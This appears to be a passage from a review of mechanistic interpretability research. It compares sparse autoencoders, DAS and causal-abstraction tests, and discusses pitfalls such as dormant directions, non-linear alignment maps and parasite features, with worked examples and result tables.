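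Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they reran the experiment without the filter, so part of the gain comes from something else. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, while the published scores for the other methods cover every concept. The result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well and can be recognised in advance, but not that an SAE can steer towards whichever concept a user asks for. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that the features with the highest correlation scores are often not the best for steering.

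Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), whose paper *Steering LLMs?* provoked Potts's song, relabelled SAE features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most selectively. They dropped rare tags, along with features that failed a version of Arad and colleagues' test, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these labels scored about the same as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed when only the judge's rating for the concept's presence was counted, so the rest of the deficit comes from fluency and from following the instruction. This fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

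When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly AxBench's original result, which suggests that the choice of features and labels caused the improvement. But their SAE scores came from concepts chosen because an SAE feature matched them well, while the LoRA scores they used for comparison came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, perhaps because they are simpler, and LoRA might have too. Steering strength does not explain the improvement either. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper reports choosing the strength separately for every concept.

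Their fix is supervised, since it uses thousands of posts that people have tagged. It shows that the dictionary's directions are useful after all, but finding the right ones requires labelled data, which is much of what Potts and his colleagues had claimed.

Steering with hidden vectors has since caught up with prompting on AxBench, but without SAEs. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's hidden vectors and found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others. Most steering methods add the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a small function to imitate the effect of a prompt, using the hidden vector at each token to set the steering strength there. Their best versions outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting. This approach also depends on supervision, because it learns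 from the model's responses when prompted for the concept.

### Testing algorithms instead of concepts

AxBench tests whether a direction corresponds to a concept, but it doesn't address causal abstraction's main concern, which is whether the concept has a role in an algorithm.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the closer test. It specifies a high-level model for each task and compares how well methods find that model's variables inside a network. One hypothesis is that a network answering a multiple-choice question works out the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the two questions use different letters. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the network answer with the base's second letter. If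 the swap transfers the answer letter instead, the network will give a letter from the source.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with SAE features and with ordinary neurons. They used the high-level model's predictions to learn which features or neurons to swap, so the SAE method had supervision too. The table gives the highest IIA at any layer of Gemma-2-2B, in percent.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole hidden vector |
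|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colours | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | 88 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Continent of a city | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |

Mueller and colleagues aren't surprised that DAS did well, since it was the only method that built its features with supervision. They treat its performance as a target for unsupervised methods. The comparison with neurons is more damaging for SAEs, because the researchers selected SAE features and neurons in the same way. An SAE is supposed to untangle what individual neurons mix together, yet its features were generally no better than the neurons and sometimes much worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, describes substantial improvements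 from non-linear methods, so DAS is not the upper limit.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

One objection to naming the concept first is that researchers will find only what they thought to look for. *Position* makes this objection by distinguishing tasks that take the concept as an input from tasks that produce it as an output. AxBench is the first kind of task, because it starts with a list of concepts. That list came from the labels of SAE features, so an unsupervised method had already proposed what to test.

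*Position* cites work on news headlines and Congressional speeches as evidence that researchers can make discoveries with SAEs. SAEs trained on these texts produced many features, including ones for protest and for complaints about inaction in Congress, and researchers could then ask which features predict clicks or a speaker's party. But those discoveries are about texts and readers, not how a network computes. Anthropic's work with a related method is more relevant, because its aim is to find the concepts that a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem or while adding numbers.

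Potts considers it misleading to promise that SAEs can discover concepts without a hypothesis. An SAE has a fixed number of features, while the number of possible concepts may be infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important ones. But this shows only that SAEs miss some concepts, as a researcher's list of hypotheses also will. Potts admits that causal methods have a related weakness. They need carefully matched pairs of inputs, and researchers may "stack the deck" in favour of their hypothesis when they choose the pairs.

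The best evidence that SAEs can reveal something unexpected inside a language model comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), of which Geiger is a senior author. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts, such as weekdays, years, temperatures and colours, that Llama 3.1 8B represents as curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. All five types of SAE that they trained spread each manifold over many overlapping features, instead of the small, fixed group that would be ideal. On the manifold for years, some features responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

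This could explain some of the poor steering results. If a feature covers only a small piece of a curve, raising its activation pushes the hidden vector off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative findings about SAEs come from reading features one at a time.

They therefore looked for groups of features, using only data on which features are active together. Let s_i be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted the model

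p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active in general. J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as features for Monday and Thursday might. A strong link of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same manifold. Without any labels, this procedure recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

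Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things. They recommend it only until better methods exist, and as a way to generate hypotheses. For known concepts, they also intervened by moving hidden vectors gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. The same experiment on the new group would test whether the model uses that group to judge how uncertain a measurement is.

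## Whether a passed intervention test shows a real mechanism

An intervention can change a model's output as predicted even when the network normally computes its answer without the hypothesised variable. Critics of causal abstraction have described several ways this can happen, and Geiger himself co-wrote one of the papers.

### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a swap that works by combining two directions in the hidden vector. The first direction varies with the input but does not affect the rest of the network. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning its value is about the same on every input. A swap along a line between the two uses the first direction's variation to activate the dormant one.

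Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. We take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. We then replace the sum of the first two units in the base run with their sum in the source run, while keeping their difference fixed.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
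|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with the sum of the first two units from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The swap gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, so the sum of the first two units has perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). But the swap leaves the third unit at 1 and sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces in that unit.

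Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass on the position of the repeated name. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for this position in the residual stream (the running total of all the layers' outputs) at layer 8, and another inside that layer's MLP, which contributes almost nothing according to the earlier work. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights ignore and swapped only what remained.

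| What they swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the other name. The direction in the MLP depended mostly on its ignored part, and swapping this direction had more effect than swapping the whole MLP activation. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion, but accept the direction in the residual stream as a real representation of the name's position.

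Geiger co-wrote both this paper and a reply to its earlier version, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) published under the same title. The reply, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), rejects the word "illusion". In the three-unit network, the sum of the first two units is x and so is their difference. Twice the second unit is the sum minus the difference, so we can write the output as x − x + x. On this reading, the network contains two extra copies of the input that cancel out, and the swap reveals one by changing it without the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had considered this possibility in 2023 and found it implausible, because such cancelling copies would have to exist in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network. Both sides agree on what every swap does but disagree about whether an explanation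 may rely on states that the network never reaches by itself, so no experiment on the three-unit network could settle this.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test, because it would reject the third unit, which does carry x. They calculate that the output after the swap would drop from 5 to 1.8, but this assumes that the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. They add in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1 and that this makes the drop larger, but the output with rescaling is 5, so there is no drop. The rescaled test would also accept the sum of the first two units, so in this network it can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one.

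Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so an IIA of 4.2% already counts as a failure to find the variable. The preference measure can fall by half without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. This tests only the trivial hypothesis that the direction holds the source's answer, and the direction would probably not work for other facts. Makelov and colleagues say in the 2024 version that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task, they got nearly the same results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

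### Any network, any algorithm

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, meaning any invertible re-description of the hidden vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
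- No two inputs give the same hidden vector at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention on the network, given the right map. Since the hidden vector determines the input, a complicated enough map can treat every case separately and send each swapped combination to a hidden vector that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

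The researchers also tested whether such a map can be learned from examples, which the theorem does not establish, by using reversible neural networks as maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations had found the two equality variables in early layers but did much worse in the third. The more powerful maps reached almost perfect IIA in every layer. They also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

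Results were similar for the sentences about Mary and John, tested in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but the maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the beginning. The IIA of rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

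Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form, and there is evidence that such variables exist, at least in small networks. But if researchers allow any map, a high score may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does. Sutter and colleagues suspect that rotations are closer to the truth for the Pythia models, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Researchers working on probes faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, and they never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

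In their article on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had shown that on a simple enough theory of computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network matched through a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But this alone does not make the algorithm a good explanation, because we usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces because she compares the two relations, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If an algorithm matches only the cases used to find it, it gives us no reason to expect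 similar success on new cases.

They add that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary maps even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true of only one of the algorithms tested, which stores the identity of the first object and whose IIA stayed at about 50%. The point about new inputs has better support, because IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set.

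### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If good explanations predict new behaviour, then variables located by intervention should help predict when a model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), including Icard and Potts, tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used five tasks, including the price ranges from the Alpaca study, the sentences about who gave what to whom, factual recall, and the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. For each task, they located the variables with ordinary prompts and then tried two changes that should not matter, such as a different currency symbol or names in another language. For each new prompt, they predicted whether the model's answer would be right.

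Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new prompt as the source and ordinary prompts that the network answered correctly as bases. It copies only the located variable into each base and checks whether the output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the swaps succeed, the network has probably computed the variable properly despite the unfamiliar format, so its answer is likely to be right. The alternatives were the network's confidence in its answer and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the hidden vector at the prompt's last token. The scores are AUROC, as in AxBench's detection test.

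| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who gave what to whom, names from another language | 98% to 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90% to 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

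Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on ordinary prompts, and confidence scored slightly higher on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU's subjects, such as law and algebra, have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the high-level model covers only a small part of what the network does.

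A high IIA did not guarantee good predictions. Among the directions tested, those with higher IIA usually predicted correctness better, but this pattern disappeared once IIA was close to 1. Some directions in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes badly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore propose prediction as an additional way to choose between directions with similar IIA. They located their variables with DAS, so the study supports using simple maps but does not show how complicated a map can become before its predictions fail.

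### Parasite features

Using only linear maps does not remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the false hypothesis that a model that follows English grammar makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. If this were true, the model would write "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". The model does not do this, but it represents the subject's gender and has a separate direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

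Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden vector is (gender, number), where −1 stands for masculine or singular and 1 for feminine or plural, and that the verb depends only on the sign of the second coordinate. The base is a man, (−1, −1), and the source is a woman, (1, −1). If we swap gender and hold number fixed, we get (1, −1), and the verb correctly stays singular. But an equally valid linear description of the vector uses the coordinates gender and (number − 1.5 × gender). For the base, the second coordinate is now −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If we hold it at 0.5 and change gender from −1 to 1, number becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The verb turns plural, as the false hypothesis predicts, although the network never links gender to number.

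A rotation could not quite do this, because its coordinates must be at right angles and it cannot stretch anything. In this example, it can move number from −1 only as far as 0, the boundary between singular and plural. If the two genders were three times as far apart, a rotation would also succeed.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, even if the two are unrelated. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case. The network may use both directions in a parasite feature for other purposes, so the defence that ignored directions are harmless does not apply.

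The experiments used maps slightly more expressive than the rotations of standard DAS. Each map rotates the whole hidden vector and then applies any invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. With such a map, interventions could make the gender of the subject control the verb in Pythia 1B, and rotations did less well. The model's ordinary sentences already refute this hypothesis, so nobody would seriously propose it, but a parasite feature is more dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible.

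Their example is the carry in two-digit addition, a task from the MIB benchmark. The hypothesis is that Llama 3.1 8B records whether the last digits add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more expressive maps appeared to find it, with high accuracy at layer 20.

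To check, Sutter and colleagues moved hidden vectors to points all over the two-dimensional subspace they had found. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10, but ordinary sums all lay in a middle region where the answer did not change. When they repeated the test for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. They could also use the separation between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

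They then removed the subspace. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on the subspace, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

These results don't favour unsupervised methods. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have a similar fault if it compresses two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and one that steers outputs, into a single feature. They did not test this.

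### Checks beyond the swap

A simple check is to remove the part of the network in question, and some earlier findings pass it. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons they had linked to addition, Llama got most ordinary sums wrong. Their conclusion therefore has support that the supposed carry variable lacks.

Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the map. The rotations in the Alpaca study passed this check, but the reversible networks scored 100% on untrained Pythia models, so the same score on a trained model would be very little evidence of a real mechanism. Test inputs should also differ in kind from the training inputs, for example by using new names or currencies, because a map can do well on new combinations of familiar names and still fail on new names.

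Researchers can also check whether a swap puts the network into a state it never normally reaches. Satchel Grant, Potts and others (2025), as Sutter and colleagues explain, call such states divergent representations. They call the divergence harmless if it affects only directions that the network ignores, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. The value of 2 in the second unit of the three-unit network is a clear example of pernicious divergence. But this check can miss a parasite feature. If a swap moves a sentence about a woman into the plural region, the resulting hidden vector may be much like those for ordinary plural sentences, so the state looks normal even though the model would never reach it from that sentence.
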